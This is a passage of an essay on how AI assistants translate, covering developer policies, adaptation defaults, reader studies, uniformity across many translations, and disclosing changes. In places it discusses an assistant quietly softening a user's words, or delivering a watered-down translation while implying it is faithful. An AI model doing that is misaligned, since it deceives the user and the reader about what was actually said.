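The policy affects translation in two ways. If local law forced ChatGPT to omit a passage from a translated article, the duty to disclose omissions should apply, since the translation is part of the response. OpenAI also states in the Model Spec that localization must not override any rule above the level of a "guideline", its weakest kind of instruction, except to comply with the law. In the 2025 edition, the rule against making unrequested changes to a user's text ranks above that level, so a ChatGPT adapted for a particular country would still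 have to follow it.

This commitment covers OpenAI's own consumer products. Developers who build apps on its models are encouraged to follow it but don't have to.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to work out what the user wants from a particular exchange, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so major edits would be too liberal.

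The manager's email is more like the essay. Improving an essay's flow and translating an email into Japanese both call for text that reads well, and neither request invites the assistant to change what the writer thinks. But the principle leaves a lot of room between too literal and too liberal, and replacing the baseball idiom with "let's do a brilliant job" is not obviously either.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to deliver a watered-down result while pretending to do otherwise, which it considers a form of dishonesty. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should be open about not helping fully. This rule clearly applies if Claude translates an insult as something milder because it finds the insult distasteful. It applies less clearly if Claude believes the milder phrase is what a Japanese speaker would say, because then Claude isn't knowingly giving the user less than it could.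 Much of the softening that worries users could come from this belief.

The constitution mentions translation when it explains whose instructions Claude should follow. If Claude interprets between two people, the person who asked for the translation is its "principal", whose instructions carry weight, and the other person isn't. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards the other person. This tells Claude whose instructions to follow when the two people's interests conflict, which Nord's idea of loyalty does not. For example, Claude should be honest with a colleague in Osaka who receives a softened email, but the colleague doesn't get to decide how Claude translates it.

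Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are more general. Their aim is for Gemini to be as helpful as possible while avoiding output that could cause real-world harm or offence. An accurate translation of an insult is both helpful and offensive, so this aim alone doesn't settle how Gemini should translate one.

### Which decisions the rules settle

The table applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules to the manager's email, assuming that the manager typed only "translate this into Japanese".

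| Possible change | What the rules imply | What they leave to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the criticism | Not allowed | Nothing |
| Make the criticism milder without saying so | Not allowed if it changes what the colleague will understand | How strong a Japanese phrase has to be to match "disappointed" |
| Replace "Thanksgiving" with "26 November" | OpenAI's rule favours keeping the name and suggesting the date in a note | Whether a date that gives the same deadline counts as a change |
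| Replace the baseball idiom | No clear answer | Whether the image is part of what the manager wants to convey |
| Choose a form of address | The model has to choose one | Which form suits two people it knows little about |

The rules are clearest about insults and criticism, because changing either without saying so can deceive someone. They are less clear about the holiday, because replacing its name with a date gives the colleague the same deadline, arguably more clearly. This uncertainty matters little in a conversation, where the assistant can add the date or the original name below the translation.

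It matters more when a developer has asked for the translation alone, as a company might when it sends thousands of messages automatically. OpenAI tells the assistant to carry on without asking questions in such cases, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. Some readers won't know when the deadline is if the model keeps "Thanksgiving", but if it writes "26 November", the sender isn't told that the wording has changed.

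## How far should an assistant adapt when the user has not said?

A user who types only "translate this into German" has told the assistant nothing about the reader or the purpose. Developers' rules leave many of the resulting choices open, so the assistant needs a default. Four candidates cover most of what translators and researchers recommend:

- keep everything, and explain in notes whatever the reader may not understand;
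- infer the purpose of the text and adapt to it;
- adapt wording and references, but never the writer's claims or attitude;
- ask the user first, or offer two versions.

Most people with views close to these positions were writing about human translators or about what translation software should be able to do. This section infers defaults for an assistant from their views, though few of these writers would apply one rule to every text.

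### The case for each default

Vladimir Nabokov's 1964 English version of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* is an extreme example of keeping references and explaining them. The translation is deliberately literal, and its commentary is far longer than the poem. The best argument for this approach is that readers can skip a note but can't recover a reference that the translator has removed.

For *Translating food is translating culture*, Chen and Zhang (2025) interviewed 22 Australians who knew no Chinese about English subtitles from a documentary on Cantonese food. The subtitles translated yum cha, a restaurant meal of small dishes with tea, as "morning tea", and interviewees often pictured a mid-morning break. They translated dim sum, the dishes themselves, as "refreshments", which made interviewees think of drinks or of fruit and pastries. The interviewees tended to prefer the foreign terms with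 minimal explanation.

But "morning tea" is a literal translation of the Chinese. By keeping the words, the subtitler replaced a reference to a Cantonese meal with a reference to an Australian habit. An assistant that keeps everything can make the same mistake, and will add a note only if it notices that the phrase means something else to the reader.

Skopos theorists would have the assistant start from the translation's purpose. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) similarly says software should suit its output to the audience and context, which may mean explaining content or warning about cultural misunderstandings. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) points out that the right amount of adaptation depends on the application. A recipe app might suggest local ingredients, while a health chatbot might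 do better to avoid adaptations that could stereotype its users.

An assistant sees the text but often doesn't know how it will be used. A tenant may want an angry letter translated so they can send it, while a lawyer may want to read the same letter as evidence. The assistant may also misjudge the audience. Zhou and colleagues argue that collections of cultural facts drawn from online discussion mainly record stereotypes, because they miss whatever people don't think to comment on. An assistant that learned about German readers from such collections could adapt a text to a stereotype of them.

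The third candidate, which protects claims and attitude, combines interpreters' rules against softening with the freedom some interpreters have to replace idioms. The argument for making this a general default is that people mostly rely on a message for what the writer asserts, wants and feels, so the assistant can change the rest with less risk. But it is hard to tell which parts carry the writer's claims and attitude, because a mention of a holiday can set a deadline and a polite "It is possible" can be a refusal.

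When a client supplies no brief, a careful human translator asks for guidance, and one question often settles many choices. But people may not want to be asked. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) describes a commercial system whose developers put considerable effort into tools that let users resolve ambiguities by marking the structure of a sentence or choosing among translations of a word or phrase. Users rarely touched these tools and overwhelmingly preferred automatic output, even when it was imperfect.

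Marking the structure of a sentence is much harder than saying who will read a letter, so the Logovista experience is only a weak argument against asking. If the assistant offers two versions instead, a user who can't read either one needs a gloss of each to choose between them.

### Five requests

The table gives a judgement of how well each default would handle five requests when the user has specified only which language to use.

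| Request | Keep and explain | Adapt to the purpose | Adapt all but claims and attitude | Ask, or offer two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness statement | Good, with notes on idioms | Risky, as the assistant may tidy the evidence | Good for idioms, risky for references | Good |
| Angry letter to a landlord | Accurate but stiff | Poor if the assistant softens it | Good | Good |
| Marketing email | Poor | Good, if the facts stay the same | Good | Good, with glosses |
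| Novel's dialogue | Poor | Good, if the assistant knows the whole book | Good, on the same condition | Practical only once per book |
| School exercise | Good for a child's own homework | Depends on a guess | Risky, as a coin can be part of the sum | Good |

Asking the user does well throughout the table because the table leaves out the effort of answering. A tenant with one letter to translate can answer a question, but a company that translates 10,000 emails overnight can't answer one for each email.

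A Mexican witness might write that a man threatened to *partirme la madre*. The words suggest breaking the witness's mother, but the idiom means beating the witness severely. "Beat the hell out of me" has the right force, and a literal version with a note would also work. Adapting a reference, however, can change the testimony. If the witness says the man stood two *cuadras* (blocks) away, "200 metres" adds precision the witness never offered. An assistant that adapts to the purpose might also decide that the police want a clear account and delete the witness's "I think". It will avoid this only if it recognizes that evidence has to stay as the witness gave it, and then it will behave much like an assistant that keeps everything.

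A tenant in Germany writes to their landlord in English: "You're a liar. Fix the heating by Friday or I'm calling the council." An assistant that reasons from the letter's purpose may conclude that the tenant wants a warm flat and that insults won't help. It may be right, but the tenant may also want a record of how bad things have become. *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of AI help with email, warns that a model can write polite, generic text that erases the writer's humour, casualness and cultural references. A translation could lose the tenant's anger in the same way.

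Protecting claims and attitude works better here. The assistant can open with *Sehr geehrter Herr Braun*, literally "very honoured Mr Braun", because Germans begin even furious letters this way. It must keep "liar", and it should keep the threat to call the council. A tenants' association might be more useful to call, but the tenant didn't threaten to call one. The assistant can suggest the association, or a milder letter, below the translation.

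Neither keeping nor explaining the pun works for the cheese shop's "Will you brie mine?" A note about the pun helps the shop's owner, but customers still get an email without a joke. Both kinds of adaptation allow a new joke about cheese. An assistant focused on sales might also add "France's favourite brie" if it thought the phrase would sell more, but one that preserves the original's factual claims would not, because the phrase adds a new one.

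One case shows how much the audience matters. In *More on AI Translation*, languagehat (2025) quotes Victoria Livingstone, who used to check translations for a living. A television notice asked viewers to imagine water pollution as rubber duckies, over a picture of thousands of them. Her colleague from Mexico City found a literal Spanish version bizarre, and they believe they settled on "toys". ChatGPT recently gave Livingstone the literal version. She calls that translation uninspired, but she had given ChatGPT only the phrase, and with yellow ducks on the screen a literal translation might have worked well enough.

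Livingstone also cites an example from the translator Daniel Hahn, the French line of dialogue "T'es fatigué, toi?" It means "Are you tired?", but it also shows the gender of one character and marks a change from formal to informal address. Modern English "you" can't do either, so a translation can't keep everything, and a footnote would interrupt the conversation. "You tired?" might suggest the new intimacy. To choose it, the assistant has to know how the characters spoke to each other earlier, and that context matters more here than the default it follows.

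The school exercise might be a problem in which Maya has three quarters and a dime, and the answer is 85 cents. The euro has no 25-cent coin, so an assistant that swaps in 20-cent coins changes the answer to 70. A child doing American homework needs the original coins and a note of their value, while a teacher in Milan may prefer a new problem. The assistant can find out which user it is helping by asking one question.

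Adults may also misjudge what children want. *Child and adult readers' processing of foreignized elements*, an eye-tracking study of translated Chinese picture books, found that children favoured foreign elements when the text was fairly easy, while adults preferred domestication regardless of difficulty. Kruger complained in an earlier study of South African picture books, *Child and adult readers' processing of foreign elements*, that scholars on both sides often argue from intuition.

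Of the three defaults that don't depend on the user's reply, adapting everything except claims and attitude works best on these requests. It needs an exception for references that someone may rely on as facts, such as a distance given in evidence or a coin used in a calculation. Asking the user is still better when a wrong guess about the purpose would have serious consequences.

### Do readers want fluency?

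*The impact of foreignising translation strategies* (Su, 2025) directly tested an assumption often made by people who favour adaptation, that readers want a text that doesn't feel foreign. It compared two English versions of a story adapted from a short Chinese novel, one mainly domesticated and one mainly foreignized. Australian readers reported no significant difference in how immersed they felt. Eye tracking showed that they looked more often at the foreign items, but this extra attention made no detectable difference over the text as a whole.

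In *Comparing Translation Strategies for Idioms in Subtitles*, Yonamine (2025) reports a result that favours domestication. She showed 79 Brazilians a clip from the Australian film *The Dish* with Portuguese subtitles. When a character complains of being treated like "a pack of galahs", some viewers read about galah cockatoos and others about donkeys, a more familiar insult in Portuguese. Viewers later recognized 48% of the domesticated idioms they had seen and 39% of the foreignized ones. But Yonamine tested memory of the wording, not understanding, and all the viewers knew enough English to follow some of the original dialogue.

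*To be or not to be* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2023) compares human and machine translations of a Kurt Vonnegut story, based on responses from 223 readers. Catalan readers found the human translation more engaging than either the raw machine translation or one that professionals had corrected. Dutch readers found the English original most engaging, followed by the corrected machine translation, though its lead over the human translation could be due to chance. Professional reviewers had called the human translations extremely good and the machine ones extremely bad, a noticeably larger difference than the Dutch readers saw.

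The machine translations in that study came from systems older than today's assistants, but its finding that audiences disagreed is probably less dated. *Thinking through Translation Reception* makes the general point that readers differ too much for one translation to suit them all.

Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas (2025), in *To MT or not to MT*, used the same story to ask whether readers enjoy a translation more when it is easier to read. Passages that had called for a creative solution took more effort to read, with the most effort in the human translation and the least in the machine translation. After interviewing participants, the researchers suspected that this effort went with enjoyment. The study had eight participants, two for each version, so this is only a hypothesis.

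*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. Fifteen keen readers compared published English translations of 15 new French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions drafted, reviewed and revised by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After reading about 30 pages of each version, readers chose the human one in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When they compared short passages side by side, they chose the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%). Results varied widely by book, with readers choosing the AI passage 4% of the time for one novel and 88% for another.

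Readers mostly gave fluency as their reason, citing smoothness in 15 of the 19 choices in favour of the human translation. In one AI version, a character's "legs refuse obedience", while the human translator wrote that they won't do what they're told. Yet readers also preferred the AI's "bento containers" to the human translator's "plastic containers". They seem to have wanted natural sentences but not necessarily familiar objects, which fits what the Australians said about yum cha.

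A follow-up covered only two books and five readers, who preferred the human version far more strongly when the translation was into Spanish, French, Polish or Japanese, choosing it for 103 of 111 passages. This suggests that an assistant that translates well into English may not translate as well into Japanese.

An assistant may not have to give up much accuracy to write naturally. It can face a hard choice between the two over a single pun, but rarely over a whole paragraph. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) scored 130,486 paragraphs from 106 translated novels for how closely their grammar resembled that of novels written in English, and for how well they preserved the meaning. They interpret a negative correlation between the two scores as a sign of a trade-off, but the correlation was only −0.04 overall and −0.09 for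 paragraphs under 100 words, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. The meaning score was also computed automatically, and such scores can favour literal wording, which might by itself produce a weak negative correlation.

None of this shows that readers' preferences should decide how an assistant translates a letter. The landlord might well prefer a pleasant one.

### Does one habit matter more across millions of texts?

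Suppose a thousand translators each have to translate the same Chinese image, and 700 replace it while 300 keep it. Someone who reads widely will still come across the image. If one model does all the translations and always replaces the image, readers won't see it, even if each translation is as good as the human average. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) therefore argues that researchers have to measure diversity across many texts. The usual quality scores are calculated for one translation at a time, so they don't measure this loss.

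Different models may also share a tendency, as all eight in Wang and Di's study did with the "hot bun", so switching assistants may not help.

Some evidence suggests that translations are becoming more alike. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that machine translation used a less varied vocabulary, and that machine translations corrected by people stayed closer in style to machine output than to human work. In Griebel and Underwood's collection, human translations vary widely on both scores, while machine translations cluster at the faithful end. Some of the human variation may exist because the translators worked in different periods.

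Studies of writing suggest the same. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when models rewrote texts, they preserved the meaning but made the styles more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, reviews controlled experiments and finds only partial support for the claim that writing is becoming more uniform. In one of those experiments, writers who received ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike.

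The trend may also be older than AI assistants. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained software to guess researchers' native languages from their academic English. The software's scores fell by 10 to 12 points over three periods, but the largest drop came before assistants existed, around the time neural machine translation arrived in 2016. The later drop was small enough to be chance. But when a model rewrote the papers, the traces of the native language faded further.

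The large number of texts that assistants translate is some reason for them to keep cultural references by default. Source texts vary in their dishes, names and places, and keeping these preserves that variety. A model that replaces them may reuse a few substitutes, as models did when they renamed the children in school mathematics problems. But translations that keep the references can still have a uniform prose style, and a literal default could make them all stiff in the same way.

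Personal settings might help more. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that writers who share an assistant can drift towards one norm, whereas some kinds of personalization let each keep a separate style. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025), three small models received 20 examples of a particular translator's work. A classifier then matched 24–32% of their output to that translator, up from 8–10%, with no loss on an automatic quality score. Most people who want a letter translated won't supply 20 examples, so the default will still shape most translations.

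### Telling the user what changed

How much an assistant adapts is separate from how much it discloses, so disclosure needs its own default. Disclosing a change doesn't always make it acceptable, because a tenant who never reads the assistant's note will still send the softened letter. A strict translation may need a note too, since the target language can force a choice that the tenant would want to know about.

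A short note should cover changes that could affect what the reader believes, does or feels about the writer. For the landlord's letter it could read:

> "Council" is *Stadtverwaltung*, the city administration. *Stadtrat* would mean the elected councillors. "You're a liar" is *Sie sind ein Lügner*, with the formal "you". The greeting is the standard one for a formal letter.

The note includes the harshest sentence in German, so the tenant can check it elsewhere. This is more useful than a promise that nothing has changed, because the assistant may not notice that it has softened the wording. The note leaves out word order and other routine differences, which would bury the important points. The assistant could offer a full list of differences on request.

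Even this note is longer than the letter. Users who read such notes every day may start to skip them, and some will paste one into a letter by accident. A developer who wants only the translation could have the model put its notes in a separate field, where staff can check them later.

Researchers have little evidence about how people use these notes, partly because their studies often leave the notes out. Merx and colleagues, for instance, told their models to give only the translation.

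Readers may also need an explanation, but a different one. The landlord does not need a comment on *Stadtrat*. For the food documentary, a few words in the text would be enough, such as "yum cha, a meal of small dishes with tea".

Notes are least practical in live speech, because an interpreter who reported every change would soon fall behind. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) lists changes that human interpreters make, including compressing sentences, spelling out what a speaker implies and replacing jokes. In its example of compression, a sentence about an "alarming" rise in sea levels and an "unprecedented" challenge for coastal communities becomes a short statement that warming and rising seas challenge coasts. The short version loses both adjectives and much of the speaker's attitude.

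A live system could instead announce at the start that it shortens sentences and may replace jokes, and it could provide a full transcript afterwards. It should interrupt only when a misunderstanding could affect a decision. When speakers take turns, it can also correct itself aloud, as in the study's example of a system that confuses left and right and then apologizes. Subtitles have no room for notes either, but a streaming service could publish its policy on jokes and cultural references beside the programme.

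Ferstler and colleagues want publishers to disclose fully when AI made a translation. Readers in their study could hardly tell the AI and human versions apart, identifying the AI one in 17 of 30 comparisons, so readers can't be expected to work it out for themselves. In 28 of the 30, they believed that the version they preferred was the human one. This doesn't show that a label would spoil a book for them, because they may simply have assumed that the better translation must be human.

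### When author, user and reader disagree

The assistant could let the user decide how far to adapt, within two limits. It shouldn't present words as the author's if they change what the author said, and it shouldn't mislead readers about something they will act on. This is one way to combine Nord's principle of loyalty to author, user and reader with Anthropic's rule that the user directs Claude.

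The tenant can have a milder letter on request, because the tenant is the author. If the landlord pastes in the angry letter and asks for the gist without the insults, the assistant can provide it. The tenant might want the landlord to read every word but can't compel it. The assistant should call its version a summary, say that the original is angry, and include the Friday deadline.

The case is harder when an employer asks for a politer translation of workers' safety complaints to pass on to an inspector. The employer is the user, but the inspector will take the words as the workers' own and may judge the danger by how alarmed the workers sound. The assistant should offer either a faithful translation or a summary clearly labeled as the employer's.

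When the user hasn't said how much to adapt, the person who most needs protection is usually the one who is absent or can't check the translation. In the letter to the landlord, the assistant should therefore keep the tenant's anger, whether the tenant or the landlord asks for the translation. The tenant can't read the German, and if the landlord asks, the tenant isn't there to object.

A novel's author may want the foreign words kept, the publisher may want them replaced, and readers may disagree among themselves. An assistant working for the publisher usually can't tell what the author has agreed to. It can keep the words in its first draft and list the ones the publisher might want to replace, so the publisher can ask the author before printing.
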